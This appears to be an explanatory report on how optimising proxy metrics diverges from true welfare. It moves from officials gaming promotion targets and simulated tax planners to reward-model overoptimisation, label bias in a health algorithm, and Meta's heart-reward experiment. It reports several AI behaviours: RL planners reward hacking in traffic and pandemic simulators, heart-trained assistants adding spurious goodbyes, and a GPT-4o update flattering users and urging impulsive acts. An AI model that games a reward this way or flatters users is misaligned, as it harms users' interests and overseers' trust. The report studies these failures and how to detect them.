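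Officials also responded when the central government changed the metric. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), whose study appears in Plausibly Exogenous' *Promotion* (2024), examined new promotion criteria that rewarded officials for reducing particular kinds of water pollution at borders, and found progress there. But pollution targets can also go wrong. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a drop in air pollution around the time a city signed contracts with the firm running its monitoring stations. A reform affected such contracts where city leaders were young enough for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. Lower readings from monitors run by a firm that has just won business from the city are weak evidence of cleaner air.

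### Falsified growth and lopsided growth

Officials can also falsify GDP by inventing a factory's output, which raises the metric but changes nothing else. Auditors can deal with this kind of fraud. But when an official gets a real factory built, the metric, people's incomes and the amount of smoke all rise, and auditors can't help because the output figures are correct.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez tried to measure how much governments exaggerate growth. He compared reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night, which governments can't easily fake. Economies differ in how much light they use, so he looked for a pattern across many countries. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies, and that the difference was larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate.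 He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

Yongwei Nian studied falsification within China, using a 2009 reform that punished officials for manipulating economic data. Counties' exposure to the reform varied more or less by chance. The reform reduced manipulation by an amount equal to 5% of reported growth, or half a percentage point for a county reporting 10%. This is compatible with Martínez's 35%, because Nian measured how much exaggeration one reform removed, while Martínez estimated the total, averaged over many countries.

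Falsified statistics can't explain the extra pollution Jia found, because reporting false output doesn't cause pollution. If connected governors also exaggerated their growth, the real gain in GDP was smaller than the statistics suggest, and the extra pollution was even larger relative to that gain.

### One economy, four rewards

Researchers can rerun a simulated economy with a different target, which is impossible with a real country's history. They also define welfare with a formula, so they can calculate exactly how far a metric departs from it. However, welfare in the simulation includes only what the formula contains, and simulated people may not behave like real ones.

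Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TaxAI*, built a simulator in which up to 10,000 households decide how much to save and how long to work. Firms turn capital and labour into output, and a government sets its spending and its taxes on income and wealth. A household's utility in a year is log c − h³/3, where c is its consumption and h its hours of work. Both the households and the government learn by reinforcement learning, and the researchers can choose among four rewards for the government:

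- *Growth*: the percentage change in GDP.
- *Equality*: minus the Gini index of income times the Gini index of wealth.
- *Welfare*: the sum of all households' utilities.
- *Mixture*: a weighted sum of the other three.

The table shows results for 100 households under seven training algorithms. GDP per head is in millions of the simulator's units.

| Algorithm | GDP per head, growth reward | GDP per head, welfare reward | Welfare, welfare reward | Wealth Gini, welfare reward |
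|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMFAC | 12 | 2.8 | 3,722 | 0.48 |
| MAPPO | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3,335 | 0.61 |
| HAA2C | 14 | 13.9 | 2,113 | 0.51 |
| HAPPO | 16 | 16.3 | 1,986 | 0.52 |
| HATRPO | 17 | 17.3 | 1,945 | 0.52 |
| MADDPG | 11 | 1.0 | 1,345 | 0.61 |
| IPPO | 16 | 8.4 | 1,035 | 0.62 |

The economy with the highest welfare had about a sixth of the GDP of the richest one. Switching the reward from growth to welfare cut GDP by between about half and nine-tenths for BMFAC, MADDPG and IPPO. For the other four algorithms, the reported GDP figures under the two rewards match to within rounding. Either the reward made no difference or both sets of figures come from the same runs, so these results are poor evidence about the reward's effect.

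MADDPG is the clearest case of growth at the expense of welfare. With the growth reward, average utility was −22.7 a year. It was 8.7 for the richest tenth of households, −24.1 for the next 40% and −25.6 for the poorest half. The richest tenth consumed about 190 times as much as the poorest half.

Early in that training run, however, the government raised taxes on income and wealth, and inequality fell. The simulation stops if inequality passes a set limit, so sustaining growth for many years requires some equality. This resembles the budget example when income depended on health and education. Some of the other algorithms raised GDP, equality and welfare together under the growth reward, although welfare stayed below its maximum. The harm from a metric therefore depended on the algorithm that optimized it as well as on what the metric left out.

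BMFAC achieved the lowest wealth inequality with the equality reward. Different algorithms favoured different parts of the mixed reward, even though the formula was the same.

### Rewarding an index instead

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to directly maximise a small index, equality multiplied by productivity. The simulated economy has four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Some are much better builders than others. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

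The product of equality and productivity ranks outcomes in the same order as their equally weighted geometric mean, so it favours a balance between the two. Among the tax systems Zheng and colleagues compared, the one with no taxes always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality, so a planner judging by productivity alone would have chosen it.

The learned taxes beat Emmanuel Saez's formula, a leading one in economics, on equality times productivity by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten, even though high earners learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax. Zheng and colleagues also tried a different objective, an average of workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The ranking of the Saez taxes and a simplified version of American federal taxes depended on the objective. The Saez taxes always did better on the weighted average, but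 the American taxes often did better on equality times productivity.

A test with people suggests that some of the learned taxes' advantage might not survive outside the simulator. In the first version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that, with simulated workers, learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez formula. With human participants earning real money, the trade-off was similar under both, although the learned taxes did better on the income-weighted measure. The later paper warns against applying its conclusions to the real world.

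Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, adapted the method to Covid-19 in the United States. Simulated state governments choose how strict their restrictions are, and a federal government chooses how much to pay citizens. Each maximises

F = αH + (1 − α)E

where H is a health index based on deaths, E is an economic index based on output, and α is the weight on health. Under the loosest possible restrictions H is 0 and E is 1, and under the strictest H is 1 and E is 0. The researchers set each α to the value that put the policies governments had really followed in the best light.

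The learned policies imposed strict rules early and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, they led to fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and 4.7% higher federal welfare than the real policies. Welfare also rose for 33 of the 51 state-level governments (counting the District of Columbia as one). The learned federal policy paid out $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal government gave to health relative to the economy, the learned policy paid out $4.4 trillion. Researchers could use the simulator to find a good policy for either set of weights, but not to determine which set was right.

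Trott and colleagues also changed how strongly restrictions affected infections and unemployment. The learned policies kept their advantage in most cases, though not when both effects were very different from the original estimates. This is a useful test of the simulator's estimates, but not of its structure. The model had a single variant of the virus and nobody could catch it twice, so the test can't show how a policy would cope with reinfection.

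Later work has extended learned planners to other problems. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) discusses incentives for sharing fisheries and pastures, where people acting separately can exhaust a resource they could all have kept using. Goals conflict less in such cases because a good planner can leave everyone better off.

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a preprint, describes an index that multiplies scores for agency, well-being and economic stability. The index depends on how far an economy automates work, how much income it redistributes and how many people have jobs. Agents trained to maximise it found a solution with high automation and low redistribution, in which the well-being score made up for the others. Kandasamy did not intend this result and proposes a separate minimum for redistribution. This is one simulation by one independent researcher, but it shows that multiplying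 scores doesn't by itself prevent such trade-offs.

### Wrong rewards and more capable planners

The fault in the index in Kandasamy's simulation was unexpected, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced faults deliberately in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained planners on nine flawed rewards and scored the planners on the correct rewards, using simulators of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. Some rewards gave the right components the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one monitored only part of the road.

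They varied the planners' capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell abruptly at a particular size.

In the pandemic task, a planner tightens, loosens or maintains restrictions in a simulated city based on Austin, Texas. The true reward combines health, the economy and political cost, and the flawed reward leaves out political cost. Planners with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did so while few people were visibly ill, which carries a political cost in the true reward. Above a certain network size, the true reward dropped sharply. Giving the planner better information through more testing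 for infection left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true reward slightly.

Trott and colleagues' learned policies also imposed restrictions early, but counted as a 4.7% improvement because their index had no term for political unpopularity. Someone who would accept unpopularity in exchange for fewer deaths could say that Pan and colleagues' larger planners were the better ones. The researchers chose which formula to treat as the "true" reward in these experiments.

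The result of one of the traffic tasks is harder to dispute. The true reward favours short commutes, and the flawed reward favours a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars they control merge onto the motorway, which slows other drivers a little. Larger networks keep their cars stopped on the slip road. Average speed rises because the many cars already on the motorway go faster, but the cars on the slip road never complete their commutes.

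Most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true ones, and the correlation often stayed high after training. Planners still engaged in reward hacking, raising the flawed reward while lowering the true one. This is direct evidence that a good correlation doesn't make a metric safe to optimise.

The abrupt drops mean that results from small networks may give no warning about larger ones. But Pan and colleagues trained each network separately, so the drops don't show that the true reward falls suddenly during a single training run. When the researchers varied the length of training in the Atari game, the true reward rose along with the flawed one at first and then declined. The networks were also tiny (one that served as a safe example had a single layer of four units), so the sizes at which their behaviour changed don't indicate the size at which a modern model's behaviour might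 change.

### Spotting a bad policy without the true reward

A city that can't observe the true reward needs some other warning. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one, usually a smaller network that people have checked and found acceptable. They ran the new policy and measured, at regular intervals, how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation, using one of two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. The detector uses either the mean or the range of these measurements over the run.

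The table gives the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw | Bad policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, part of road | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
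| Merging traffic, speed for commute | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. In the pandemic task, the range detector did well, but the mean Jensen–Shannon detector did worse than guessing. Perhaps the large planners differed greatly from the trusted one on a few important days, and averaging over the whole run would dilute those differences.

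These percentages are also rough, because the pandemic task has only six bad policies and seven acceptable ones. That makes 42 pairs to compare, and the range detector ordered 37 of them correctly. Each bad policy appears in seven pairs, so a single one could move the score by up to 17 percentage points.

The detectors also measure difference rather than harm, so they could flag a policy that found a better way to control the epidemic as well as one that exploited the reward. The researchers could tell which detector suited which task only because they had labelled the policies using the true reward, which the city doesn't have.

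## What a reward model learns from a single metric

Pan and colleagues gave their simulated planners rewards written as formulas, but a chat company has no formula for hearts, so it has to learn r̂ from past replies and the hearts they received. Learning the reward might help, because a model that has already read a great deal of human writing could pick up what hearts usually stand for as well as which replies get them. Whether it does depends on what training encourages the model to learn.

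### The target of training

Let x stand for a prompt and a reply together, and let M be 1 if the user added a heart and 0 if not. Suppose that of many replies of the same kind, 12% got a heart. The model has to give them all one score, r. If it trains on squared error, its average penalty is

E[ (r − M)² | x ] = (r − E[M | x])² + Var(M | x)

The variance doesn't depend on r, so the penalty is smallest when r equals the expected metric E[M | x], which is 0.12.

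For yes-or-no labels, developers more often use cross-entropy. If p is the true probability of a heart, the average penalty is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is zero only at r = p. The expected value of M is also p, so both methods have the same target.

Reward models that learn from pairs of replies have a slightly different target. Their training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers reply a to reply b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the replies' scores. If this assumption holds, the difference between the two scores converges to the log-odds that an annotator prefers a to b. The scores then describe the annotators' choices, much as the heart model's scores describe taps on a button.

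A real model learns the expected metric only if it is flexible enough, training finds the minimum, and the data include enough examples of every kind of x. The last condition is the hardest to meet.

### What more data can't fix

The difference between the learned reward and the index splits into estimation error and the metric-index gap:

r̂(x) − I(x) = [ r̂(x) − E(M | x) ] + [ E(M | x) − I(x) ]

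where I(x) is the expected index. The warm goodnight to the user who couldn't sleep had an estimation error of 0.3 and a metric-index gap of 1.4. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many goodnights might cut the estimation error to 0.03. The learned reward would still be 1.43 too high. With unlimited data it would be 1.4 too high, and the company would have a perfect predictor of hearts.

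In that limit, maximising r̂ is the same as maximising the expected number of hearts, so the learned reward has the same metric-index gap as the metric itself. Anything that goes wrong when a planner maximises the metric directly also goes wrong here.

The subtraction makes sense only on a common scale, because the probability of a heart lies between 0 and 1 while a survey answer might run from 0 to 10. To compare reward models with one another, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and rescaled the scores they treated as the truth to have a variance of 1. The chat company could standardise hearts and survey scores in the same way. A different scale would change the size of the gap, but not whether replies rank differently on the two measures.

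### Predicting cost in place of need

A health algorithm widely used in the United States is a real example of this inheritance. Hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program, which predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year from past insurance claims. In this report's terms, the patient's need for care is the index and cost is the metric.

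The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, with small and similar estimation error. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059.

But at any given score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that may include difficulty in getting to a clinic and distrust of doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately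 has to reproduce that difference, even if, like this one, it doesn't use race as an input. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their training labels. The table shows whom each model put in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
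|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions reduced the costs captured by about a quarter and increased the illness captured by about 40%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. More claims data could not have reduced the excess this way, because the old model was already predicting cost correctly.

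A count of conditions also has a metric-index gap, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same cost bias in models they trained on a public national survey, so it isn't limited to one company's software. They reduced it considerably with standard methods for correcting bias between groups. Using these methods requires knowing which groups the metric treats unfairly, and a company that counts hearts may not know which kinds of reply get more hearts than they deserve.

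### When a better predictor is a worse guide

Changing a model to predict the metric better can also make it predict the index worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains how this happens, using the example of the models that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Developers train these models to predict arrests because nobody can observe all offending.

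Two defendants may have the same number of past arrests even though one is from a more heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that defendant has probably committed fewer than the other, but he is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood data predicts arrests more accurately, but gives the higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend.

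The general result follows from a short calculation. Let Y be the true outcome, X the inputs the model already has, and Z the extra one. Write A for the prediction of the proxy from X alone, and B for the prediction from X and Z. Then

E[(B − Y)²] = E[(A − Y)²] + E[Var(B | X)] − 2 · E[Cov(B, Y | X)]

If B has no relationship, or a negative one, with the true outcome once X is known, the covariance term can't reduce the error, so adding Z makes the prediction of Y worse or leaves it unchanged. A positive relationship helps only if the average covariance is more than half the average variance.

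For the heart model, Z might be the number of emojis in a reply. If replies with more emojis get more hearts but lower survey scores than otherwise similar replies, the company would do better to leave the emoji count out of the model. Its data on hearts can show the first relationship, but it needs survey scores to find the second. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had the same difficulty. They had records of later arrests for 25,918 cases but had to simulate the offending, and whether the neighbourhood belonged in the model depended on how strongly they assumed it affected behaviour. Their work therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

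A larger reward model can detect features of a text that a smaller one misses, so it resembles a model with more inputs. It should predict hearts better, but it could also learn more of the ways hearts differ from welfare.

### Low training error, high regret

A reward learned from limited data has its own errors in addition to the gap. Some arise from features that merely accompany a high metric. If informative replies earn hearts and also tend to be long, a model may learn to reward length. This does little harm while long replies are informative, but a policy can make replies longer without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces many human concerns to one score. A policy can often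 produce these traits more easily than it can produce a better answer.

With enough examples of long, empty replies, the model would learn that users don't like them. But the training data come mostly from the reference policy, which may rarely write such replies. Training minimises the average error over those data, so even a large error on a kind of reply that seldom appears hardly affects the average.

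Suppose one in 10,000 of the old assistant's replies is a full page of emojis. No user would give such a reply a heart, but the reward model predicts a heart with probability 0.9. Its predictions for all other replies are exactly right, so its average error is 0.00009. A test on 5,000 fresh replies would probably include no pages of emojis. Yet a policy trained hard on this reward would produce only pages of emojis and earn no hearts.

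A policy's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best available policy would. The emoji policy has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the old assistant, which is within the range Gao and colleagues explored. Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, even when the only aim is to collect hearts.

Best-of-N selection has a guarantee, but it weakens as N grows. If ε is the average size of the estimation error under the reference policy, the average error on selected replies is at most Nε, because selection can't make any reply more than N times as likely. This holds whether the company selects by r̂ or by the true expected metric, so selecting by r̂ instead of the true expected metric can lower expected hearts by at most 2Nε. With ε = 0.00009, this limit is 0.0007 at N = 4. At N = 10,000 it is 1.8, which is too large to guarantee anything because hearts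 per reply can't fall by more than 1. At that N, the page of emojis is among the candidates 63% of the time and is selected whenever it appears.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Zhu and co-authors about reward models trained on comparisons. In a simple setting, the standard estimate of the reward converges to the truth as data accumulate, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward where the data leave it uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the right replies.

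### Scaling laws for reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used language models of the GPT-3 generation to measure the damage from estimation error. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

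With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they run out. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400, and the gain is 1.25. Halving β doubles the gain and moves the peak to 25 nats. Best-of-N would need about 200 billion draws to reach that peak, so in practice it would never overoptimise.

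The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is much stronger support than a close fit to old data. β fell smoothly as the proxy models grew, and more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but going over the same ones four times did not help. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, and the larger one gained less from optimisation but overshot at almost the same KL divergence.

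"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the downturn mainly to extremal failure, since the replies drift away from the training data, while ordinary noise only lowers α. The paper also calculates the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times along the way. If α and β stayed the same, the final score would rise by β · d · log k, because each new reward model would have data closer to what the policy was then producing. The paper doesn't test this prediction.

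Fresh labels would still come from the gold model, which limits what the experiment can show about welfare. In the terms used here, the gold score is both the metric and the index, so the metric-index gap is zero by construction and the whole downturn comes from estimation error. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people really want as a further source of overoptimisation and the main limitation of their work. A chat company would face both this mismatch and estimation error.

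Some developers avoid a separate reward model by training the assistant directly on people's choices between replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

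Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a developer has n comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√( min{ log n, K } )

They explain this with a theoretical model in which the values of different replies are independent and normally distributed, so comparing some replies reveals nothing about the others. A set of n comparisons involves at most 2n replies, and the best of 2n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log 2n) standard deviations above the average. The policy can't expect to gain more than that, however far it moves. Even with unlimited data, its gain can't exceed √(2K) standard deviations.

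They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. With accurate labels, a straight line in √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score. For the smallest proxy, though, a line in log n fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √(log n), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%.

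The law suggests increasing K in step with log n, so that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more optimisation. But it describes the best gain a developer could reach, and the researchers used the gold model to find the best N. A company without a gold model could easily go past that N. The theory also doesn't include a downturn. Its ideal proxy gives an average score to any reply it has no information about, so extra optimisation is useless but harmless. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell, which suggests that trained reward models don't reliably default to an average score. Here too, success is measured against the source of the labels, so the law doesn't show whether a more accurate model of hearts would improve anyone's life.

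### What averaging removes

Learning does remove one kind of error, the noise in individual hearts, which arises because people press the button by accident or forget that it exists. If replies of some kind earn hearts 10% of the time, 900 examples are enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A policy that maximises r̂ then favours kinds of reply that earn hearts more often on average, rather than particular replies that got them by luck.

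Suppose M = I + noise, and the noise averages zero for every x. Then E(M | x) equals I(x), so the metric-index gap disappears and a well-trained r̂ is a better guide than the raw count. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly prove that extra inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise.

Aouad and colleagues tested a form of this by adding randomness to the gold model's choices, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. Gains still followed the same curve, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more data before they average out. But errors that depend on the reply don't average out. If nearly everyone gives extra hearts to warm goodbyes, a reward model trained on a million more examples will only learn the size of that extra more precisely.

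### Satellite maps of wealth

Averaging also makes predictions vary less than the things they predict. Household surveys are expensive, so researchers train models to estimate wealth from satellite images. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2026), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, did this for about 69,000 survey sites in 30 African countries. The metric was a wealth index from 0 to 100, based on what households own. The models explained 74% to 76% of the variation at sites they hadn't seen, but their estimates were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones. For each extra point of true wealth, the prediction rose by only 0.79 points on average.

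This happens even when training works perfectly. A photograph can't distinguish every rich village from every poor one, and the prediction with the lowest squared error for villages that look alike is their average wealth. If the predictions are exactly E(M | x), then

Var(M) = Var( E[M | x] ) + E[ Var(M | x) ]

so a model that explains 75% of the variance produces predictions with only 75% of the variance. The slope of predicted against true wealth is then also 0.75, close to the 0.79 that Pettersson and colleagues measured.

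The estimation error is zero in this ideal case, but treating the predictions as measurements still leads to mistakes. Suppose average wealth is 35 and a government sends aid to every place below 15. With a slope of 0.79, places whose true wealth is 10 have an average prediction of about 15.3, so many of them would get no aid. An index that penalises inequality would be too high, because the map shows less inequality than there is. An aid programme that raised wealth by 5 points would seem to have raised it by about 4.

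Two methods correct for this without new surveys. The simpler one fits the line between true and predicted wealth on sites held back from training, then inverts it. The other uses Tweedie's formula to push each prediction away from the values where predictions cluster. On regional averages, the Tweedie method raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 points to 2.39. Both methods assume that places with the same true wealth get the same average prediction whether or not they received aid. A programme that paid for metal roofs might break this assumption by making villages look richer than they had become.

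Stretching the scale linearly doesn't change the ranking of places, so it wouldn't change which reply best-of-N chose either. For a chat company, the loss of information matters more. If the reward model can't distinguish users who want a quick answer from users who want company based on the conversation, it scores replies to both by the average, and the policy learns to write for an average user who may not exist.

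### Could pretraining bring the reward closer to the index?

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned much about what makes a reply kind, accurate or useful. If it is trained on few labels, it might predict hearts from these general qualities and miss the exceptions. Its scores could then match the index more closely than hearts do.

This requires the two terms in the error decomposition, the estimation error and the metric-index gap, to have opposite signs, so that they partly cancel. Suppose a model hasn't yet learned how many hearts warm goodnights collect, and scores the goodnight in the earlier example at 0.3, when its expected metric is 1.2 and its index is −0.2. The estimation error of −0.9 then offsets part of the gap of 1.4, and the score overstates the index by only 0.5. More data would correct the score to 1.2 and so increase the overstatement to 1.4.

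Cancellation is likely only if the general rule, that good replies earn hearts, is easier to learn than the exceptions. The reverse is just as easy to imagine, since warmth, length and emojis are simple to detect, while good advice about a quarrel is hard to recognize. A model that learned these surface features first would initially track the index less closely than the hearts do.

The experiments give the hopeful view limited support. In Gao and colleagues' results, larger pretrained reward models held up better under optimisation even with the same number of comparisons, and the work on direct training found that larger models relied less on length. But researchers checked those models against a gold model or GPT-4's verdicts, not a separate measure of welfare, so the results show that larger models generalise better from the labels, not that they correct them. The medical models were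 compared with something closer to the index and reproduced the biases in their labels, but none was a pretrained language model, so those results don't rule out the hopeful view. A company could test it by training reward models on increasing numbers of hearts, building an assistant from each with the same optimisation pressure, and comparing their users' survey scores. If pretraining helps in this way, the scores should rise at first and then fall as the models learn to predict hearts more exactly.

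## Experiments with rewards learned from reactions, votes and sales

Meta has run part of that test on its own users. Han and colleagues trained assistants with different weights on the heart model and counted the hearts each one received in live use. They didn't survey users about their lives, so the experiment shows how the weight affects the metric and the assistant's behaviour, but not how it affects a welfare index.

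### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta AI could respond to a reply with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, which they judged by retention. Hearts had the strongest positive link with retention. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The researchers admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes" and that the checks come later.

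The researchers trained the heart model on a million examples, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. Because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, the model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so the researchers kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward.

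To check the heart model, they had ten versions of the chat assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the model's scores for each version. They then compared these averages with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

The correlation is good evidence that estimation error was small when comparing whole assistants, but it doesn't measure the metric-index gap, because both sides of the comparison concern hearts. Meta also hadn't directly optimised any of the ten versions for hearts, so the correlation can't show how well the model predicts once an assistant has been trained against it.

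Han and colleagues next trained three assistants from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta assigned users to the three at random, and each assistant answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
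|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in hearts over the baseline is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate assistant and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The aggressive assistant almost certainly earned more hearts than the baseline, but the evidence that the moderate one did is weaker.

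Safety scores fell too, by similar amounts in both assistants. Han and colleagues attribute these losses to a fixed optimisation budget, in which optimising for hearts leaves less effort for the other rewards. The 16% shouldn't be taken too literally, because the helpfulness reward was learned from comparisons, and such scores have no natural zero from which to calculate a percentage. But the scores clearly fell, which fits poorly with the paper's claim of up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

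### Where the goodbyes came from

In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The heart model had correctly learned that users like to end a pleasant chat with a heart, but the assistant could write "bye" whether or not the chat had been pleasant, or had even finished. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive assistant responded with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained assistants also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

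The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. The share of replies with a goodbye rose by only about two percentage points, and even if each of those replies was twice as likely to get a heart, they would account for only two or three points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by 2% at most. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

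The count of hearts doesn't show whether a more cheerful assistant improves the welfare of someone seeking relationship support. Retention adds little evidence, because the expected effect is so small. The aggressive assistant raised the share of replies with hearts by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the earlier association would imply an increase of only about 0.02% in the odds of staying. Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as signals for future work.

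### Thumbs up at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

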